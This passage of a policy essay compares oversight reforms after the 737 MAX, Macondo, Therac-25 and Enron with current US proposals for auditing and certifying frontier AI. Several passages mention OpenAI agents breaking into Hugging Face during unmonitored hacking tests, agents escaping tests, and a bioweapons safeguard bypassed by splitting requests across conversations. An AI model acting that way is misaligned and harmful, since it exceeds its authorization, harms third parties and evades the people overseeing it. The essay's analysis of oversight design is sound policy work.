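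The door plug failure differed from MCAS, although critics of delegation often group the two, because the design was sound and the factory did not follow it. The FAA had also taken back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for MAX aircraft, which declare an individual aircraft safe to fly. From November 2019 only FAA employees could issue them. A government inspector must therefore have issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft, which Boeing delivered in October 2023. This change did not give the FAA the information it needed. With no record that anyone had opened the plug, an inspector at the end of the production line had little reason to look for missing bolts.

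### The return of Boeing's powers

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after quality problems in production. These certificates cover individual aircraft and are separate from the type certificate, which approves a design. News reports that Boeing may again "self-certify" its jets mostly refer to airworthiness certificates.

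In May 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, who managed the agency's Boeing oversight office, wrote that the FAA would expect proof of improvement on interference, independence and other matters before the next renewal. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, quoted part of his letter in her own letter asking the FAA whether Boeing had met those conditions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

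FAA officials asked their superiors much sooner, in August 2023, to let Boeing issue the certificates again for both models, citing a steady improvement in quality. DOT OIG analysed the same officials' inspection data and found that the average number of problems in each final inspection of a 737 had instead been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three in total between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787 before the request. The officials also did not know that another group in their branch had open investigations into undue pressure. The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the request.

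When the auditors asked the FAA for its criteria for returning the powers, the agency said it had some but could not produce them. It agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years. The FAA (2025) then announced that Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September, alternating weeks with government inspectors. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) said Boeing could issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. Both announcements cite Boeing's production quality, but neither gives a measurable standard that Boeing had to meet.

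The alternating weeks were still a better test than the one the officials had relied on in 2023. If Boeing's unit members had been passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped, the two sets of findings should have differed, but the FAA reported that they were comparable over eight months. This is good evidence that Boeing's staff were not noticeably more lenient while their work was being compared with the government's, but weaker evidence of what they will do now that the comparison has ended. The auditors in Gujarat, for example, reported more truthfully when they knew that others might repeat their readings. The comparison also could not reveal defects that both groups missed, and the FAA's inspector had missed the bolts.

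The door plug failure is the best argument for letting Boeing issue the certificates again. The mistake happened during assembly, about six weeks before delivery, and an inspector signing papers at the end of the line cannot watch the factory floor. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency expects its inspectors to spend more time finding defects earlier in production. If they do, the FAA may know more about Boeing's aircraft than it did when it issued every certificate itself. That depends on better audits, because the inspector general had found the FAA's audits poorly planned.

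Oversight also depends on staff. The 2020 Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists. But in February 2026 the inspector general found that another part of the FAA, the one that oversees maintenance at United Airlines, had too few inspectors and insufficient workforce planning, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

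The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the blowout and has since raised the cap to 47. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the agency oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The last such audit to cover suppliers was in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

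#### Slower approvals

Broderick notes that new aircraft and major modifications can hardly avoid the closer scrutiny that has slowed approvals. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and still had no type certificate at the end of 2025, although the fault in its engine anti-icing system explains some of the wait.

Delaying a new aircraft's certification can reduce safety as well as profits, because if the new model is safer than the one it replaces, passengers fly on the older one for longer. Nobody has shown how often this has happened since 2020, or how many design faults the extra scrutiny has caught, so it is hard to say whether the FAA is applying the right amount of scrutiny. But the law was meant to cause some delay, because Boeing had got the MAX certified quickly partly by persuading the FAA that little had changed.

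### Offshore drilling after Macondo

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010, a month after the blowout. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it. One collects royalties. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leases the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) reviews drilling permits and inspects rigs.

The break-up took revenue collection away from the people who judge whether a well is safe. But those people stayed in the department that leases the seabed, and the leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted a safety regulator whose head served a fixed term, to protect it from political pressure, but Congress did not create one. Congress also never wrote the break-up into law, so a later interior secretary could largely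 reverse it, since it had been made by a secretary's order.

The old agency could already refuse permits, so that power hardly changed. Congress gave the new bureau, BSEE, more resources to judge permits by letting it charge inspection fees and pay engineers more than normal federal rates. The early results were disappointing. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced its rules.

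The requirement for safety-management programmes was a larger change, because it covered decisions that no specific rule addressed, such as BP's last-minute changes at Macondo. The 2010 rule let companies use their own qualified staff to audit these programmes. A 2013 revision required an accredited outside auditor to lead the audits and gave every worker the authority to stop work that posed an imminent danger.

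The outside auditors were only partly independent. Each company chose and paid its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat had done. The Center for Offshore Safety, which accredited the auditors, was an industry organisation that the American Petroleum Institute had set up after the spill. BSEE reviewed audit plans and results and could order its own audit, which gave it some protection against lenient auditors if it used those powers.

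The clearest loosening concerned blowout preventers, the valves that failed to seal the Macondo well. A 2016 rule would have required companies to have this equipment verified by organisations that BSEE had approved. In 2019, before that system was running, the Trump administration dropped the approval requirement and let companies choose their own independent third parties. The Interior Department left about 80% of the 2016 rule's provisions unchanged and argued that the others added cost without improving safety. In 2023 the Biden administration restored some of the stricter requirements. When rules change with each administration, companies have a reason to delay investing in compliance and wait for the next change.

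Offshore workers gained little protection against retaliation. In July 2010 the House passed a bill to protect workers who reported hazards, but the Senate never did. Workers with the authority to stop a job may hesitate to use it if their employer can find a pretext to fire them.

### Medical devices: better reporting, the same route to market

When the Therac-25 gave patients radiation overdoses, American hospitals had no federal duty to report the accidents. Manufacturers had to report deaths and serious injuries, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depended heavily on them for information. In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that the FDA received reports of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals.

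The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report too. Within ten working days, they must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused, and tell the manufacturer about any serious injury. The Act was only partly a response to machines like the Therac-25, since Congress was also concerned about other scandals, including fractured heart valves. But it addressed one of the main problems in the Therac-25 case, because the FDA could now learn of a death even if the manufacturer denied that its machine was to blame. The Act also generally kept hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits, which gave staff one less reason not to report.

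The reporting duty has lasted for more than 35 years, though hospitals and the FDA have not always honoured it. After contaminated endoscopes spread infections, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries. From the late 1990s, the FDA also let makers of certain devices file summaries of known problems in a non-public database, so doctors who searched the public one could not see them. The non-public database held more than five million reports by 2019, when reporting by Kaiser Health News led the FDA to end the programme.

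The way most devices reach the market changed much less. A manufacturer can obtain clearance by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which is how the Therac-25 reached American hospitals. Reviewers making that comparison gave little weight to the Therac-25's new reliance on software in place of hardware safety devices. Boeing's application for approval of a new version of the 737 had the same weakness. In both cases, reviewers looked at how a product differed from its predecessor, and the maker influenced which differences they noticed.

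In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that clearance by equivalence was not designed to determine whether a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the process and still uses it to clear about 3,000 devices a year. Defenders of the process can reply that most of these devices are modest improvements to familiar products, and that requiring clinical trials for each would keep useful devices from patients. The FDA can also ask for more data and refuse clearance, but the legal question it has to answer is whether the device resembles an older one closely enough.

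### The audit overseer created after Enron

The reform with the best claim to success came from finance. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. At the time, accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and shortly after Enron's collapse Deloitte completed its review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

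In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced that system for companies that sell shares to the public. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms that fall short. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, only two of whom may be or have been certified accountants. The board's money comes mainly from fees on listed companies, so its budget does not depend on audit firms or on the annual vote in Congress that funds most agencies.

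The PCAOB can bar a firm from auditing listed companies by refusing or revoking its registration, but it does not approve a company's accounts before publication. Its inspectors can demand a firm's working papers, and they visit the largest firms every year. The Act also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. In 2024 the Supreme Court made that protection easier to use by ruling that they need not prove their employer meant to retaliate.

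Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so researchers could compare audits with and without the threat of an inspection. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examined foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the change. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after the board began inspecting its auditor, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

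These studies are stronger evidence than any available for the aviation or drilling reforms, but they measure features of ordinary audits and do not show that the board has prevented another Enron. Inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is lower.

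The independence of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has also needed defending. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million to settle SEC charges after people it had recruited from the PCAOB obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The board needs people who understand auditing, but the firms it inspects can pay them more. The drilling regulator has had a similar problem.

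The larger threat to the PCAOB has been political. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the board duplicated the SEC's work at companies' expense. Opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors in the move. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that type of bill. The board kept its legal powers, but the SEC, which must approve the board's budget, cut that budget by about 9% for 2026.

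### What lasted after each disaster

Disclosure duties have been the most durable part of these reforms. Hospitals still have to report deaths, and audit firms still have to let inspectors see their files. The aircraft industry's duty to describe safety-critical systems is newer but has so far remained intact. Congress wrote all three into law, so a company or agency that wants to remove them has to persuade legislators to repeal them. This is partly why the PCAOB survived a House vote against it.

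Oversight weakened most where officials had more freedom to decide how intensively to check and whom to trust to do it. Nine years after Macondo, the Interior Department dropped its plan to approve the organisations that verify blowout preventers. FAA officials misread their own data when they tried to return Boeing's certificates less than four years after the agency took them away. Few outsiders would have noticed the request if the inspector general had not been auditing the agency at the time.

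Such changes can have explanations other than fading memory. The FAA made its July 2026 decision after months of comparison with its own inspectors' findings, and an agency that never returned a power would give companies little reason to improve. A better way to tell learning from forgetting is to ask whether the overseer set its conditions before seeing the results. The FAA had promised to do this but has not published a measurable standard, so outsiders cannot check whether Boeing met one.

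Protection for people who report problems was weak from the start. The House passed a bill to protect offshore workers, but it never became law. Boeing's unit members do have a law, but their complaints go first to their employer, and many then waited more than a year for the FAA. Employees of listed companies are better placed because they can take a retaliation claim to the Labor Department and then to a federal court without first asking the company to investigate.

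## Current proposals for overseeing AI, tested against the past failures

In December 2026, the main American proposals for overseeing frontier AI range from a voluntary accord with the White House to bills that would let the government block a release. The earlier accidents suggest five weaknesses to look for in each proposal: safety findings made by people who answer to those who want the model released, changes that the overseer never hears about, a burden of proof on those who urge caution, early incidents that people explain away, and an overseer with conflicting duties or too little expertise.

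### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It contains a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and enough authority for the staff who oversee them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review internal reports on progress.

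The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is useful for detecting a model that pursues its own goals, but it is a poor test of whether the design was safe. Boeing's MCAS software might have passed, since it did what it was designed to do with the data it received. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that describes the Hugging Face break-in well.

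The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The promise about the board is weaker than the others, since the companies only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

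Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the president expects the companies to be "policing each other" because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. Nuclear operators had a similar reason to watch one another, but they also had INPO's inspections.

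The accord would still improve on what Boeing had in one respect, because Boeing's board had no safety committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start", and the companies can carry it out much faster than Congress can pass a law. But each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Nothing announced so far requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

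### A standards body run by the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

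The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs expensive computing and highly paid experts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies are working on the plan.

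The proposed body would have no government oversight. Stan reports that the developers first wanted it to be federally supervised, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The body's governance and enforcement powers are not yet public, so it is unclear whether it could stop a release.

FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it, because federal law generally requires brokers to belong to FINRA. A developer expelled from the AI body could keep releasing models. The SEC's supervision also helps shield FINRA from antitrust suits. Without similar supervision, three leading developers that held back a competitor's model might well face such suits. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

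The planned body would probably have more technical expertise than any government agency, and its testers would not answer to managers at the company whose model they were testing. But it would depend on a few members for most of its money, and all of them want to release models. As described so far, it is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had detailed codes but no sanctions, than to FINRA. Rules on incident reporting could still help, because if one company's agents escaped from a test, its rivals could check their own tests the same week.

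### Auditors with deeper access

Brundage and colleagues want audits that go well beyond the accord's. Their paper on frontier AI auditing defines four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit can justify. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time with limited access, which is roughly the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine how the company as a whole manages safety. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between countries. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

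A regulator could combine these assurance levels with aviation's practice of checking software more strictly when its failure would be more dangerous, and require the highest level for the most dangerous models.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 would have mattered in both the MAX and the Hugging Face cases. A level 1 auditor of the MAX might have received the same summary of the hazard assessment as the FAA, without the assumptions behind it. A level 2 auditor could have asked for the simulator records and found that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. At OpenAI, an audit of a released model would have missed an unreleased prototype in a hacking test. An auditor who examined how the company ran its tests could have asked which tests the monitoring software covered.

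Access does not give an auditor authority over a release. Arthur Andersen had ample access to Enron's books and approved them, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want new ways of paying auditors. But even a well-paid and honest auditor can only report, and somebody else has to act on the report.

### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield propose giving outsiders more authority than auditors have. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum accident rate and let the regulators decide which tests and rules would keep cars below it. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' work and could revoke their licences.

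Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods than a government agency would. It could also push them to be lenient, since a developer that dislikes a strict regulator can move to another. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this, yet they blamed the 737 MAX crashes on the FAA's weak oversight of those it had trusted to act for it. Unlike Boeing's unit members, who worked for Boeing, a licensed regulator would not work for the developer, but a weak licensing agency could still fail in the same way as the FAA.

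The agency would also need a result to measure. Car accidents are common enough to count. But if a regulator's methods allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, the agency would probably see no catastrophe for decades and might conclude that the regulator was doing well. The agency would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare the government from hiring.

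### Three bills in Congress

Two of the three main bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on private "independent verification organizations" to test models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the third, the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

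**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a June discussion draft under which the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, would license the verifiers, and developers would face penalties of $1 million per violation. The tech trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a first version on 23 July (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

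That version set duties for developers according to their size, including audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that it would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

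Supporters of private verifiers argue that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organisation that backed the July bill, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. His proposal is close to Clark and Hadfield's scheme and raises the same questions about who chooses the verifier and how to measure a catastrophe that has not happened.

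**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but CAISSI's tests are currently voluntary. The Act reverses the burden of proof more clearly than the other proposals, because a model would stay unreleased until it was approved. It is also the closest to aircraft certification, so it could repeat the FAA's mistake of approving a product based on an incomplete description. Much would depend on which updates needed a new approval.

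**The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, and the only one of the three proposals with a current Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

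The draft deals best with harm before release. The MONITOR Act's approval would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed the unmonitored tests. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Plaintiffs in a class action over the break-in already argue for similar liability under California's computer-crime law. According to Duball, they contend that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

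Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and they were at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel. Inspectors who work alongside a plant's staff may also come to see problems as the staff do, which is why the commission regularly moves them to other plants.

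All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. The old Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest. Congress could reduce the conflict by keeping promotional duties away from the regulator, or by putting the regulator outside Commerce.

| | Are findings independent of those who want release? | Does the overseer hear of changes? | Must the developer show safety first? | Do outsiders examine early incidents? | Is the overseer expert and free of conflicts? |
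|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Partly; the company hires the auditor | Only if the auditor finds them | No | Perhaps, through the auditor | Depends on the auditor |
| Developers' standards body | Of each developer, but not of the industry | If its rules require it | Undecided | Probably, through incident reports | Expert, but funded mostly by industry |
| Deeper audits | Mostly, if payment changes | Yes, at the higher levels | No | Yes, if auditors see the records | Few experienced auditors so far |
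| Licensed private regulators | Partly; developers choose their regulator | If the government requires it | If the government requires it | If the government requires it | Probably expert, but competing for customers |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly, through outside verifiers | Partly, through continuing assessments in the July version | No; the government must find a danger | Yes, through incident reports in the July version | Conflict at the Commerce Department |
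| MONITOR Act | Partly, through outside verifiers | Depends which updates need approval | Yes | The regulator could withhold the next approval until they are explained | Conflict at the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through government evaluators | Probably; evaluators work on site | Partly; models must meet standards, but the secretary decides whether to block | Probably; evaluators work on site | Conflict at the Commerce Department, and a large need for staff |

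### A problem found two weeks before release

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer finds on 1 March that users can get around a model's safeguard against helping with biological weapons by splitting a request across several conversations. The company plans to release the model on 15 March. The evaluator's manager agrees that the fault is real but wants to fix it after the launch.

| | Who else might learn of it? | Who can delay the release? | Who pays the person who can delay it? |
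|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The internal safety team, perhaps the auditor | The company's leaders | The company |
| Developers' standards body | The body, if its rules cover faults found before release | The company's leaders, unless the body gains that power | The company |
| Deeper audits | The auditor, if its access is continuous | The company's leaders | The company |
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulator | The private regulator, if it has that power | The developer, through fees |
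| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, then perhaps the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The verifier and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in the building | The commerce secretary | The government |

Two weeks is very little time for most of these arrangements. A board committee that meets four times a year has about a 15% chance of meeting in any given two-week period (14 days out of 91), and an auditor who visits once a year will probably hear of the fault months after the launch. Under the accord, therefore, the evaluator's best hope is that the new safety team has the authority to take her finding to the chief executive, who also wants the model released.

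Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block the release, but it would first have to learn of the fault, understand it and judge it dangerous enough, all by 15 March. If nobody told it, the release would go ahead. Under the MONITOR Act, the release would wait if the application was still pending. If approval had come on 20 February, the finding would help only if the developer had to report new information, as makers of large airliners must, and accepted that the fault was material. The developer might not accept this, just as Boeing did not think the stronger MCAS changed the safety assessment.

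The SAFE AI Act offers the shortest route for an evaluator's concerns to reach the government, since the evaluator could tell a government employee in the same office. Boeing's unit members had largely lost that kind of contact with the FAA by the time of the MAX. The commerce secretary would still have to stop a launch that the company, its investors and perhaps the White House wanted. FAA officials were government employees too, and they let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

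In every row, the evaluator works for the developer. She may decide not to risk her job by reporting a fault her manager already knows about, and then the auditor, verifier or secretary never hears of it. A ban on interfering with her findings, like the one that protects Boeing's unit members, would make any of these proposals work better. A duty to pass on her safety objections in her own words, before a manager can summarise them, would also improve any of them.

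### The case against a government certifier

Giving the government power over releases also gives politicians power over AI companies. An administration could approve its allies' models quickly, delay its critics' models, or demand changes that had nothing to do with safety. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. Nothing suggests that the donation bought OpenAI lenient treatment, but a licence that depended on the president's appointees would give every developer a reason to stay on good terms with the president. The strictness of the reviews could also change with the politics. Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in mid-September and signed the accord two weeks later.

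Congress could write protections against political influence into the law, such as published criteria, a fixed term for the regulator's head and a right of appeal to the courts. It did not give the head of the offshore drilling regulator a fixed term after Deepwater Horizon, so critics have reason to doubt that it would do better for AI. But oversight is also open to political influence under current law. The White House task force already negotiates safety deadlines with six companies in private meetings, and no statute sets out what it may ask for.

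Finding overseers with enough expertise is a harder problem. Trump argued that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine these models because they are so complex, and the official who approved BP's deep cement plug did not understand the equipment. Private verifiers could pay experts more than the government can, but the government would still need to know enough to tell a good verifier from a lenient one. Verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool as the developers and CAISSI.

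There are also few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The FAA has a very different task and relies on some 7,500 private designees. Congress let the offshore safety bureau pay its engineers more than normal federal rates, and it could do the same for AI evaluators.

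Certification would slow releases, as critics say, but it need not take the five years it took for the MAX. Anthropic's public flagship models came out about 11 weeks apart in the second half of 2026. If five developers kept to that pace, they would release about 24 such models a year. If each review took 30 days, a certifier would need two teams working all year, plus more for smaller models and updates. This would be expensive but possible. Each model would come out up to a month later, though the developer could work on the next one in the meantime. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time each developer would have released about seven more flagship models at the same pace.

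A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay further. American drug companies can generally begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency puts it on hold. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from holding up a model by failing to answer. But models would be released unexamined whenever the reviewers were too busy, so the rule would be safe only with enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects any release gate run by the Commerce Department's testing centre to bind only "in proportion to" the centre's capacity.
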